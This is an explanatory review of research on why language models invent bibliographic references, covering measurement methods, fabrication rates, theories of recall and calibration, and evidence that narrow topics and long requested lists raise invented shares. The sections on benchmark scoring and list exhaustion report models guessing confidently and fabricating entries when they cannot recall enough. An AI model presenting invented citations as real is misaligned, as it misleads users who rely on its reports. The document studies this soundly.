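# How Narrow Topics and Requests for Many References Lead Language Models to Invent Citations

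## What is a fabricated reference, and how is its frequency measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. When people use them to compile reading lists and bibliographies, the lists sometimes include scholarly works that do not exist. Researchers have been counting these fabricated references since shortly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The counts vary widely between models and between requests to the same model.

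Peacock, Austin and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating medical education with ChatGPT*, describe asking ChatGPT-3.5 for articles on the imaging of COVID-19 lung infection. It gave them ten real, high-impact articles from the radiology literature. When they asked for articles on diversity, equity and inclusion in radiology, it again gave them ten, but nine were fictitious and one was off topic. They guessed that ChatGPT does worse where less literature exists.

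This anecdote rests on two prompts to one chatbot, and the two topics differ in more than the size of their literatures. Ten entries was ChatGPT's default, so we can't learn anything about the effect of list length from the comparison. It still raises the question of why one model would do so well on one request and so badly on a very similar one. Answering that requires a reliable way to count fabricated references.

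### Fabricated and erroneous references

A bibliographic reference is a short description that lets a reader find a work. Harvard's *Reference List Format*, a guide to the widely used APA style, lists four elements for each entry: author, date, title and source (such as the journal or publisher). References to journal articles usually add volume and page numbers, and many end with a DOI, or digital object identifier. The DOI Foundation's *The Identifier* explains that a DOI is a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash, such as 10.1000/182. Looking up a DOI, or "resolving" it, leads to the object it identifies, usually through a web page, and it should still work after the page moves.

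A language model can write every one of these fields in perfect form even when the work doesn't exist. The problem is easiest to see in closed-book use, where the model answers from what it learned in training without searching a database or the web. It then has to reconstruct a title and DOI, whereas a chatbot with a search tool can copy them from a record it has just retrieved.

The reconstruction can fail in two ways. A fabricated reference is one for which a search finds no matching real work. An erroneous reference describes a real work but gets a detail wrong, such as the year or the DOI. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, built a system that checks for both failures by testing whether a citation corresponds to a real work and whether its details match that work. A reader can find the work behind an erroneous reference with a few minutes of searching, but a fabricated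 reference has no work behind it to find.

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023), the usual historical baseline, separates fabricated citations from real ones that contain errors. In the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote short literature reviews on 42 topics of the kind first-year students get, from the original purpose of Stonehenge to molten salt reactors. The 84 papers contained 636 citations. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. These percentages are invented shares, meaning fabricated references divided by all the references the model returned.

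Among citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, most often in dates and in volume, issue or page numbers. If Walters and Wilder had counted these errors as fabrications, their fabrication rates would have been roughly 74% and 38%. Both models are several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but measured rates still depend on whether such errors count as fabrications.

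### Checking by hand and by machine

Walters and Wilder checked each work by hand, searching Google, Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues and publishers' own sites. They accepted a work as real if they found a match or near-match on both title and authors, so a real article with the wrong journal name counted as real but with a citation error. When a work seemed not to exist, they browsed the journal issue where it should have appeared. This step is worthwhile because invented references tend to name real journals. Only 2% of the fabricated articles named a journal that does not exist.

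A search hit, however, does not prove that a paper exists. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar and points out that such ghost references are older than language models.

Tens of thousands of references are too many to check by browsing journal issues, so large studies use software to split each reference into its fields and compare them with records in big open databases. Three databases recur in the research: Crossref, an organisation through which scholarly publishers register DOIs and bibliographic details; OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works; and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers.

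Matching software tends to miss real works when its rules are strict and accept false matches when they are loose. Crossref's *The myth of perfect metadata matching* describes this as a trade-off between precision, the share of the software's matches that are correct, and recall, the share of true matches that the software finds. Crossref's *Improving our reference matching strategy to reduce incorrect citation links* reports about 150,000 wrong links in its own database, about three quarters of them from automatic matching. In a count of fabrications, a missed match raises the measured share of invented references, and a false match lowers it.

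The first of those errors can be very common. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five checking tools on 104 hand-verified references, 71 good and 33 problematic. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged fewer good references (20) but missed 15 of the problematic ones. The test set came from only three documents, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. For false matches, *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports six fabricated citations that its tool passed as verified. All six had titles very close to a real paper's, and in two of them the listed authors also matched that paper.

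One remedy is to have software flag possible fabrications and people check them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the computing education literature, looked up 904 references in Semantic Scholar and found no title match for 239. It treated these only as candidates, since an indexing gap or a badly parsed title could also prevent a match. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and the reference contained verifiably false details.

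In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references from preprints and journal articles, too many to check that way. Their first pass left 4.9% unmatched. They reduced this to 1.54% by setting aside non-academic sources and re-extracting mangled titles, then searched for the rest in Google Scholar. They compared the share still unmatched with the rate from before language models were widely used, and attributed only the excess to hallucination. For the preprint server arXiv, the excess in August 2025 was 0.39% of references.

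That figure is not comparable to Walters and Wilder's 55%, because its denominator is everything that researchers cite, most of which no chatbot suggested. Zhao and colleagues also accept a title as valid if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so the ghost paper that Tay describes would probably be counted as valid.

### Where the cut-off falls

Automatic matching also requires deciding how close a match must be, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) shows the effect of that decision most clearly. Naser gave the same prompts to ten commercial models from seven developers, on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and checked 69,557 citations against Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The audit included only small and mid-sized models.

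Each citation received a score from 0 to 100:

score = 0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Matches scoring 80 or more were "confirmed", and those scoring 65 to 79 were "probable". In the headline rates, everything below 80 counts as hallucinated.

Suppose a model cites Walters and Wilder's article with the right authors and year, but shortens the title to "Fabrication and errors in ChatGPT citations". The short title consists of six of the real title's ten distinct words, so title similarity is 60. The reference scores 36 for title, 20 for authors and 20 for year, a total of 76, so a cut-off of 80 classifies it as a hallucination. Yet a librarian could easily find the article, and Walters and Wilder's rule would presumably count it as a real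 work with an error in its title. The formula can also be too lenient. A reference with an exact title, the right year and entirely invented authors scores 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 and is counted as confirmed.

Naser recalculated every model's rate with the cut-off at 65, so that near matches counted as real. Five of the ten models show the range of effects:

| Model | Citations delivered | Real at cut-off 80 | Invented share at 80 | Invented share at 65 |
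|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 3,149 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 6,023 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 4,282 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 3,592 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 2,949 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's rate drops from 56.8% to 22.8% for the same citations, and Kimi K2.5 becomes the worst of the ten models. The worst model's rate is now about two and a half times the best model's, down from five times. Across the whole dataset, 58.3% of the citations that the strict cut-off labelled hallucinated were near matches of this kind, scoring from 65 to 79. Only 6.0% scored below 30, where Naser saw no resemblance to any indexed publication.

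To check which cut-off is closer to the truth, Naser had another language model, with web search, look up 75 citations from each band. It rated all 75 confirmed matches as real, along with 71 of the probable ones and 8 of those that had scored lower. If those proportions held for all the citations, about 17% would be invented, compared with 42% by the strict count. The 17% figure is rough, because the samples are small and the checker was itself an AI system. But it suggests that the headline rates are well above the share of cited works that don't exist, and Naser also describes them as upper bounds.

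### The denominator

GPT-5-mini has by far the lowest invented share in the table, but it also returned fewer citations that passed the strict test than DeepSeek V3.1 did on identical prompts (3,149 versus 6,023). Its low invented share therefore doesn't show that it can recall more of the literature. GPT-5-mini gave fewer citations overall, and Naser suggests that its developer may have trained it to cite only when its confidence is high.

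The arithmetic is easiest to see with two imaginary models that can each name six real works on some topic. Asked for ten, one of them names the six and makes up four more, for an invented share of 40%. The other stops at six, and its invented share is zero. They know exactly the same works. (The real counts in the table don't measure knowledge directly either, since Naser repeated prompts and one paper can appear many times among the 6,023.)

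The number of references a model returns can strengthen a finding about fabrication. In Walters and Wilder's test, GPT-4 returned 414 references and GPT-3.5 only 222, yet GPT-4 fabricated fewer, about 74 against 121, and named more than three times as many real works. Shorter lists therefore cannot explain GPT-4's improvement.

### Three rules for reading an invented share

A study's fabrication rate depends on what it counted as invented, including the cut-off it used and the types of publication it covered. Walters and Wilder's survey of earlier work lists a rate of 17% for a study by Athaluri and colleagues, but that figure covers only journal articles. With book chapters and websites included, the rate may be as high as 23%.

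The delivered count, the number of references the model returned, often differs from the requested count, the number in the prompt, so it helps to compare them. Walters and Wilder asked for at least five sources per paper. Of the 42 papers by GPT-3.5, 12 had fewer, while GPT-4 averaged almost ten sources per paper.

When interpreting a fabrication rate, it matters whether the model could search or had real papers in front of it. Naser presents the audit as a test of memory alone, but the appendix describes one set of prompts that gave the model a list of candidate papers and told it to choose five. Those answers appear to be included in the pooled rates. For the prompts that did rely on memory, 55.0% or 74.1% of references were invented at the strict cut-off, depending on the wording, compared with 42% for the whole dataset. The ten models in the table above would therefore probably have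 higher rates if they were tested only from memory.

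## Why would a model run out of real references?

A language model writes a reference the same way it writes any other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token given the text so far, and the software picks one. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that these probabilities fit an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles. In closed-book use, the model can't look references up in a catalogue and has only what training stored in its parameters.

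A language model can reproduce the reference for a famous paper very well by picking likely tokens. The title, authors and journal appeared together so often in the training text that, after the first few words, one continuation has almost all the probability. If a paper appeared only a few times, the model learns its details much less well, and many continuations are about equally likely. The model still produces a next token, and the most likely candidates are surnames, title phrases and journals that are common in the field.

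*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from marketing. When asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited an article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". No such article exists, but the journal it named is real, and a 2005 article by other people has a title that also begins "RFM and CLV". Two of the four listed authors, Chitturi and Raghunathan, share surnames with real co-authors in marketing research.

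### Famous papers and obscure ones

Niimi hypothesized that the outcome depends on how often a paper's details appeared in the training text. OpenAI doesn't publish that text, so Niimi used each paper's citation count as a stand-in. He chose twenty computer-science topics, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each, and looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. The prompt let the model leave an uncertain field blank, but it required five papers and no additional explanation, so an answer such as "I can only think of three" would have broken the instructions.

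*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026), a longer paper on the same 100 records, reports that 15 references were completely correct, 68 described real papers but had wrong details, and 17 were fabricated.

To test the hypothesis, Niimi scored each record 2, 1 or 0 for these three outcomes and split the records at the median of 818 citations. The high-citation half averaged 1.245 and the low-citation half 0.725. This gap is weaker evidence about invention than it looks, because an invented paper has no citations and Niimi doesn't explain how the 17 inventions got citation counts. If he counted them as zero, they fell into the low-citation half automatically. The published averages imply that at least 14 of the 17 were in that half.

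The best-known result leaves the inventions out. Among 81 references to real papers (83 by the totals above, a discrepancy that neither paper explains), Niimi compared each generated record with the true one, using software that scores how similar two texts are, with 1 as the maximum. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. The fitted line was

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

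so each tenfold increase in citations added about 0.2. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 reproduces the details of well-cited papers more accurately. It measures erroneous references, though, and only suggests something about fabricated ones.

The relationship also levels off. From roughly 1,000 citations upwards, many records were nearly word-for-word copies of the true ones, and the least-cited paper in this group had 1,248. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same data has its midpoint at about 90 citations. Niimi interprets this as the point where the model begins to shift from assembling a record to recalling it. The citation counts date from October 2025, but the model's training data ended in June 2024, so some papers were less cited in the training text than these numbers suggest.

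A model can get a reference wrong even when the paper has more than a thousand citations. The paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, a method for giving language models access to documents, had 12,218 citations, and GPT-4.1 still gave the wrong year and venue for it. The thousand-citation threshold is where near-perfect copies started to appear in a small sample.

In the longer paper, Niimi also examines which details are wrong. Among the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even above that. Accuracy on the publication year had almost no correlation with citations (0.038). Niimi attributes the pattern to blogs and discussions, which often mention a title and first author, while volume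 and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. He thinks the model mostly estimates the year from when the topic was active.

The recallable works on a topic are the real works that a given model can name correctly without searching. This set has no sharp boundary, because a model can recall enough about a paper to identify it and still get half the citation wrong.

Models can also make errors when citing famous papers. GPT-4.1 cited a paper called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and listed the same authors as a real, extremely well-cited paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Goodfellow led two famous papers with almost identical titles, and several surveys by other people use similar wording. Niimi calls this kind of confusion memory interference. He counted the reference as a real paper with errors, although a stricter judge could call it an invention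 because no paper has that title.

### What the theory predicts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a minimum rate of false statements for a certain kind of model. They assume ideal training data, with n documents that contain no errors and at most one fact each. The facts are arbitrary, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, so no rule lets anyone work them out.

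They also assume that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model generates pieces of information with probabilities that match, on average, how often they occur in real text.

Some facts that people will write down in future are missing from the training data. A calibrated model has to give statements it has never seen a total probability roughly equal to the share of future facts that are missing. But it can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

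The missing share is easy to estimate using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953: count the facts that appear exactly once in the data and divide by n. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample have turned up only once, about a fifth of the next facts will be new. The simplest version of the result holds with at least 99% probability:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√n

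Suppose there are a million documents, 200,000 facts appear only once, the model is perfectly calibrated, and falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one. The lower bound on the model's rate of false statements is then 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose rate of false statements is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so nobody could prove a much higher bound in general.

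This version assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. With a weaker assumption about frequencies, the error term grows with the size of the training data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound then becomes uninformative once the data are large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not inevitable. Researchers want people to notice their papers, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. Few references should therefore occur only once in the training data, except for very recent ones, and the theorem gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, since a model's parameters have to store a great deal besides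 article titles.

Kalai and Vempala expect this but don't count how often references appear. It could be less true of a little-studied topic, where more of the papers may appear only once in the training text. Still, the capacity explanation fits Niimi's results better than the theorem does. A paper with 50 citations must have appeared in the training text more than once, but GPT-4.1 tended to get the details of such papers wrong. A model seems to need far more than two repetitions of a reference to reproduce it correctly.

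The theorem also describes a situation quite different from a request for a reading list, because it leaves out the prompt and applies to models before developers fine-tune them into chatbots. Fine-tuning tends to make models both less prone to falsehoods and less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala mention in passing that a prompt can make hallucination worse, and give the example of a text that begins to name the fifteen elves of an imaginary place. No true continuation exists, and the model is unlikely to back out halfway because its training text contains few such retractions. A request for forty papers on a topic where the model can recall only twelve is a milder case of the same problem.

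### Why a model doesn't just stop

A shortage of recallable works explains why a model can't fill a long list correctly. It doesn't explain why the model fills it anyway.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the earlier theorem to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They show that producing valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them. Any model can serve as a crude validity test, which counts a statement as valid only if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the error rate of this test. Where the training data contain no pattern that separates true statements from false ones, the test makes many errors, so the model must also make many when it generates text.

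"Why Language Models Hallucinate" includes an example that is close to a bibliographic request. When asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, three chatbots each gave a specific but wrong title. They also gave the wrong year, dating the dissertation to 2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001.

They attribute this habit of answering anyway to the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − (1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only when p is above one half. Under the usual scoring, a model that guesses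 whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. On this account, developers who optimise for these scores end up with models that guess.

I find this convincing as an account of exam-style questions. Applying it to bibliographies also assumes that a habit of guessing single answers carries over to filling out lists, which Kalai and colleagues don't test.

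The request can also push a model to guess. In the prompts that relied on the models' memory alone, Naser told them to cite only papers they were confident exist, but also to list at least eight. A model that can recall only five papers on the topic can't follow both instructions.

### Recalled works recur and inventions vary

To stop in time, a model needs some signal that it has moved from recall to invention. There is decent evidence that such a signal exists, because real references tend to stay the same when someone repeats the request, unlike invented ones.

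Naser ran each prompt three times on every model. References that a model gave in only one run matched a real work 28.6% of the time, while those it gave in two or three runs matched 88.9% of the time. Agreement between models had a similar effect. Titles that only one of the ten models produced matched 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles that two models produced and 95.6% for titles that three or more produced.

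This is what we'd expect if models recall real references from strong memory traces. A strong trace leads the model to produce the same tokens every time, and different models trained on similar text have similar traces. An invented reference is one of many plausible combinations, so the next run will probably produce a different one.

The contrast between 88.9% and 28.6% probably overstates how unstable pure inventions are. Most of Naser's unmatched references resembled a real paper, and a model that garbles a real title slightly differently in each run would produce several one-off references with no match. Some of the instability must therefore come from details that vary between runs. The rule also has exceptions in both directions, since more than a quarter of the one-off references were real and about one in nine of the repeated ones had no match.

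The references that did match were mostly to well-known work. Their median citation count ranged from about 360 to about 1,130 depending on the model, while Naser puts the typical median in these fields between 50 and 100. Some of that gap comes from the prompts, half of which asked for the "most important and influential papers". But we'd also expect a gap if models can recall mainly famous works.

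Several researchers have tried to read the signal directly from the model. Agrawal, Suzgun, Mackey and Kalai did so for bibliographies in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023). Kalai and Vempala cite that paper among several whose results suggest that models "know" in a limited sense. Researchers can often identify a false statement from the model's internal state, the probabilities it assigned to the tokens, or its answers to further questions. Kalai and colleagues cite Agrawal and co-authors for the last method, in which inconsistent answers to related questions reveal that a reference is invented.

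That a researcher can extract the signal doesn't mean that the model will use it when writing a list.

### What happens when the correct answers run out

The closest experimental test of this used trivia questions. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) wrote 95 questions, each with several correct answers but no more than fifteen, and prompted models to list 25. One prompt began a list of the 25 colours in the Olympic rings, although the rings have only five colours. Since the correct answers had to run out before the list reached 25, the experiment shows what the models produced next.

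The models almost always gave correct answers first, then wrong ones, then repeats of items already on the list. This order held for every model and dataset tested, and in each case it was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁸).

Larger models gave more correct answers, but when they ran out, they were more likely to invent new items, whereas small models mostly repeated earlier ones. When asked about people and things with invented names, such as a comic artist who doesn't exist, the smallest models in the Pythia family gave wrong answers in about 15% of their output, and the larger ones in over 30%. Inventions are harder to spot than repetitions, so a more capable model can produce a list that looks better but is more misleading.

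Ivgi and colleagues then removed the number 25 from the prompt, so that a model could stop at any point. The models still invented answers, and the average number of inventions rose from 2.9 in smaller Pythia models to 6.2 in larger ones. They also told chat-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they couldn't recall any more. Nearly all of these models gave more wrong answers than before, so we should be cautious about relying on a request that a chatbot include only references it is certain of.

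In applying this experiment to references, I would trust the order of events more than any of the rates. The models were all open ones from 2024 or earlier (Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3), and today's commercial chatbots may be better at stopping. Even the largest Llama 3 chat model in the experiment often ended its lists early. Trivia answers are also only a word or two long, while a reference has many parts that can go wrong separately.

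### A simple model

The argument so far fits into a small calculation. It is only an illustration, and none of these studies proposes it. Suppose that a model can recall M works on a topic, lists all of them first, and fills the rest of a list of N places with inventions. The invented share is then

max(0, 1 − M/N)

If a model can recall 12 real references on a topic (M = 12), it invents none when asked for 10, eight when asked for 20 (40%), and 28 when asked for 40 (70%). If it can recall only four (M = 4), it invents six when asked for 10 (60%).

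M depends on both the model and the topic. It can't be larger than the number of eligible works (real works that satisfy every condition in the request), and it will usually be much smaller.

A sudden switch from perfect recall to pure invention is unrealistic, since Niimi's results suggest that recall declines gradually from famous papers to obscure ones. Chance also affects recall, because chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness. Ivgi and colleagues found that more randomness led to fewer correct answers and more wrong ones, perhaps because the model sometimes skips a fact it could have recalled.

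In a more realistic version, the probability that an entry is real falls steadily along the list. Suppose the first entry is real with probability M/(M + 1), and each later entry's probability is M/(M + 1) times the previous one's. An endless list would then contain M real works on average. With M = 12, the first entry has a 92% chance of being real, the tenth 45% and the fortieth 4%. The table shows the share of invented entries under both versions.

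| Recallable works (M) | How recall ends | 10 references | 20 references | 40 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Suddenly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | Gradually | 12% | 22% | 37% |
| 12 | Suddenly | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 12 | Gradually | 34% | 52% | 71% |
| 4 | Suddenly | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | Gradually | 64% | 80% | 90% |

Whether recall fades gradually or stops abruptly matters most for short lists. If it fades gradually, even a short list on a topic the model covers well can include an invented reference.

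Both versions assume that the model gives as many references as the user requests, so a fair test of the predictions that follow has to check how many it gave.

One prediction is that, in lists of the same length, a larger share of the references will be invented when the topic is narrow and little-studied, because M is smaller. Another is that later entries in a list will be invented more often than earlier ones. This assumes that the model lists its best-remembered works first, as Ivgi and colleagues observed for trivia. If a user asks for alphabetical or date order, this pattern might disappear even though the number of inventions stays the same.

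The remaining prediction is that lengthening a list begins to do harm at shorter lengths on narrow topics, where M is small. In the sudden version, going from five references to ten raises the invented share from 20% to 60% when M = 4 and has no effect when M = 12. Going from ten to forty adds 30 percentage points when M = 4 and 70 when M = 12, because the share on the narrow topic was already 60% and had less room to rise. An experiment that compares only long lists could therefore find a smaller effect of length on the narrow topic without contradicting the model.

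Any effect of list length might instead come from strain on the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Niimi gives this explanation for preliminary tests in which longer requests produced more inventions, though he reports no figures. Those tests were part of the reason he limited his requests to five papers. His explanation seems doubtful for lists of a few dozen references, which fill only a few pages. If length itself is the problem, a request for forty references should go wrong even on a topic where the model can recall hundreds of works, whereas most of the forty should be real if the problem is a shortage of works the model can recall.

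## Do narrower and less studied topics draw more invented references?

If models invent references because they run out of works they can recall, they should invent more of them on topics where they can recall fewer works. Several research teams have looked for this pattern, and most report finding it. But topics can be narrow in different ways, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

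A topic can be narrow because the question is specific, because researchers have published little about it, or because people outside the specialty rarely mention it. These properties often occur together, but a specific question can have a large literature. For example, how well phone apps treat depression is a more specific question than what causes depression. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) note in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* that more than 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression. A model that had learned those trials well could list twenty of them without inventing any.

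Each property should reduce the number of works the model can recall. A specific question rules out most of a field's papers, and a small literature leaves fewer papers to remember. Less visible papers appear less often in the training text, so the model learns their details less well.

### Economics prompts of increasing specificity

Economists sort research by the categories of the *Journal of Economic Literature*. Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, used those categories to write prompts at three levels of specificity. They gave the prompts to GPT-3.5 and, several months later, to GPT-4.

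The broadest prompts were requests for a short summary of research in a whole category, with citations. The mid-level prompts named a well-known topic within the category, such as technological change in developing countries. The most specific prompts posed a narrower question. One example, printed in Economist Writing Every Day's *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations*, is how the car industry was changing as the supply of electric vehicles rose.

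Buchanan reports in *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations* that more than 30% of GPT-3.5's citations and more than 20% of GPT-4's referred to papers that don't exist. The problem grew as topics became more specific, and at the most specific of the three levels, 43% of GPT-4's citations were fake. If the three levels produced similar numbers of citations and GPT-4's overall rate was below 30%, the two broader levels must have averaged less than 24% fake citations.

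The most specific prompts also differed in wording. In the electric-vehicle example, Buchanan and colleagues told ChatGPT to "explain" rather than summarize, and to list its citations with the author, year and journal for each. The question also concerned a recent development, on which there was probably less to cite. The extra invented citations could therefore come from the specificity, the format, the recency of the subject or a mix of these. Comparing the broadest level with the middle one would better isolate the effect of specificity, since those two prompts are worded almost identically.

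Buchanan attributes the effect to the training data containing less about niche topics. This may well be right, but the study's design can't separate this cause from other possible ones. Both models are long out of date, so the study now matters mainly as an early measurement of the effect.

### Six reviews of three psychiatric disorders

Linardon and colleagues compared topics within a single field. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o to act as an academic researcher and write literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 peer-reviewed citations, preferably from the last ten years. They started a new session for each review.

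They chose three disorders. Major depression is widely known and heavily studied, binge eating disorder is moderately known and studied, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance, is less known and less studied. For each disorder, they asked for a general overview of its causes, impacts and treatments, and a specialized review of digital treatments. Only about a dozen trials have tested digital treatments for binge eating disorder, and even fewer have tested them for body dysmorphic disorder.

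Linardon and colleagues checked every reference by hand, using much the same procedure as Walters and Wilder and the same rule for accepting a work as real.

GPT-4o returned 176 references and invented 35 of them:

| Disorder | General review | Specialized review | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
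| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| All three | 17 of 102 (16.7%) | 18 of 74 (24.3%) | 35 of 176 (19.9%) |

The invented share was almost five times as high for the two less-studied disorders as for depression. Linardon and colleagues report that a difference between disorders this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = .001). However, their test treats the 176 references as independent, though all of them come from six responses. Linardon and colleagues acknowledge that another run of the same prompt could have produced a noticeably better or worse review.

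A more cautious approach is to rank the six reviews by rate. The two on depression have the lowest rates, which would happen by chance in about one in 15 such experiments if the disorder made no difference. This result is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than a one-in-a-thousand result would be.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of public visibility from that of the size of the literature, because the disorders differ in both. The rate of invented references didn't rise steadily with obscurity either. Body dysmorphic disorder is the more obscure of the two less-studied disorders, but its rate was practically the same as that of binge eating disorder (29% and 28%).

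The evidence that more specific questions draw more invented references is weaker. Across all three disorders, the specialized reviews had a somewhat higher share of invented references than the general ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .21). Only binge eating disorder showed a clear increase, from 17% to 46%. For body dysmorphic disorder the rate fell, even though digital treatments for it have the fewest published trials. GPT-4o also gave fewer than the 20 requested references only in that review, which may have left less room for invented ones. The fall could equally be due to chance, since each prompt was run only once.

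An even smaller experiment suggests the opposite. Linardon and colleagues describe a test of Bard, then Google's chatbot, by McGowan and co-authors (2023). Bard gave ten citations on a broad topic, the evidence on hallucinations in schizophrenia. None was accurate, and several linked to unrelated papers. It gave five on a more specific topic, the use of natural language processing to assess suicidal behaviour. All five named the wrong authors, but their titles matched real papers, so they were erroneous rather than fabricated.

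Fifteen citations from one chatbot are weak evidence, and Bard may have looked some of them up, since its citations came with links. Still, the result is a reminder that a specific topic can be a familiar one. Research that uses natural language processing is partly AI research, and people write about AI constantly online.

### Comparing disciplines

Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*, instead compared whole disciplines, the natural sciences and the humanities. Two researchers independently prompted ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to write introductions to papers, with citations, and checked whether the citations and DOIs were correct. Linardon and colleagues report that 27.3% of the citations were fabricated in the natural sciences and 23.4% in the humanities, and say that the two disciplines did not differ.

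Naser describes the same paper as a study of 3,451 citations from four models, with hallucination rates above 80% for prompts about lower-income countries. The published abstract mentions only GPT-3.5 and the two disciplines, which matches Linardon and colleagues' description but not Naser's, so Mugaanyi and co-authors' paper isn't a sound source for the claim about lower-income countries. Its actual finding provides little evidence about narrow topics, because the natural sciences and the humanities both have enormous literatures.

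Naser's own comparison is more informative because each of the four domains in the audit had 25 or 26 topics, and the ten models received the same kinds of prompts for all of them. At the strict cut-off, 26.6% of citations counted as hallucinated in natural language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. The domain affected the rate more than whether the prompt requested recent or foundational papers.

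Like the audit's overall rate, these rates are probably lower than they would be for models working from memory, because they seem to include the answers in which models picked papers from a supplied list. Those answers may also have narrowed the gaps between domains, because picking from a list should be about equally easy in every domain.

Naser attributes the order of the domains to the training data. AI researchers post much of their work on arXiv and discuss it in blogs, whereas structural engineers mostly publish in subscription journals with small readerships. On this account, models do badly in structural engineering because its papers are rarely available or discussed online.

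### Forty areas of computer science

The largest comparison of this kind, *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), covers only computer science. Xu and colleagues tested thirteen models released between December 2024 and September 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For each of forty areas in arXiv's subject classification, they asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed format, so a model that followed the instructions couldn't stop early. They then searched for every title in bibliographic databases and on the web. Half of the requests had web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, but this made little difference on average or for most individual models.

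The models returned about 332,000 usable references, and Xu and colleagues could not match 50.3% of them to a real title. Averaged over the models, the unmatched share ranged from 28.8% in Computation and Language (arXiv's name for natural language processing) to 80.2% in Digital Libraries. Even for the most accurate model, from DeepSeek, the share ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in the catch-all category Other Computer Science.

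The results can't separate the effect of an area of computer science from the effect of the paper chosen to represent it. Each prompt asked for references in an area that were "related to" that area's representative paper, so a prompt about "Networking and Internet Architecture" might have covered only a small part of networking. Differences between areas therefore don't establish that models' knowledge is far better in some areas than in others.

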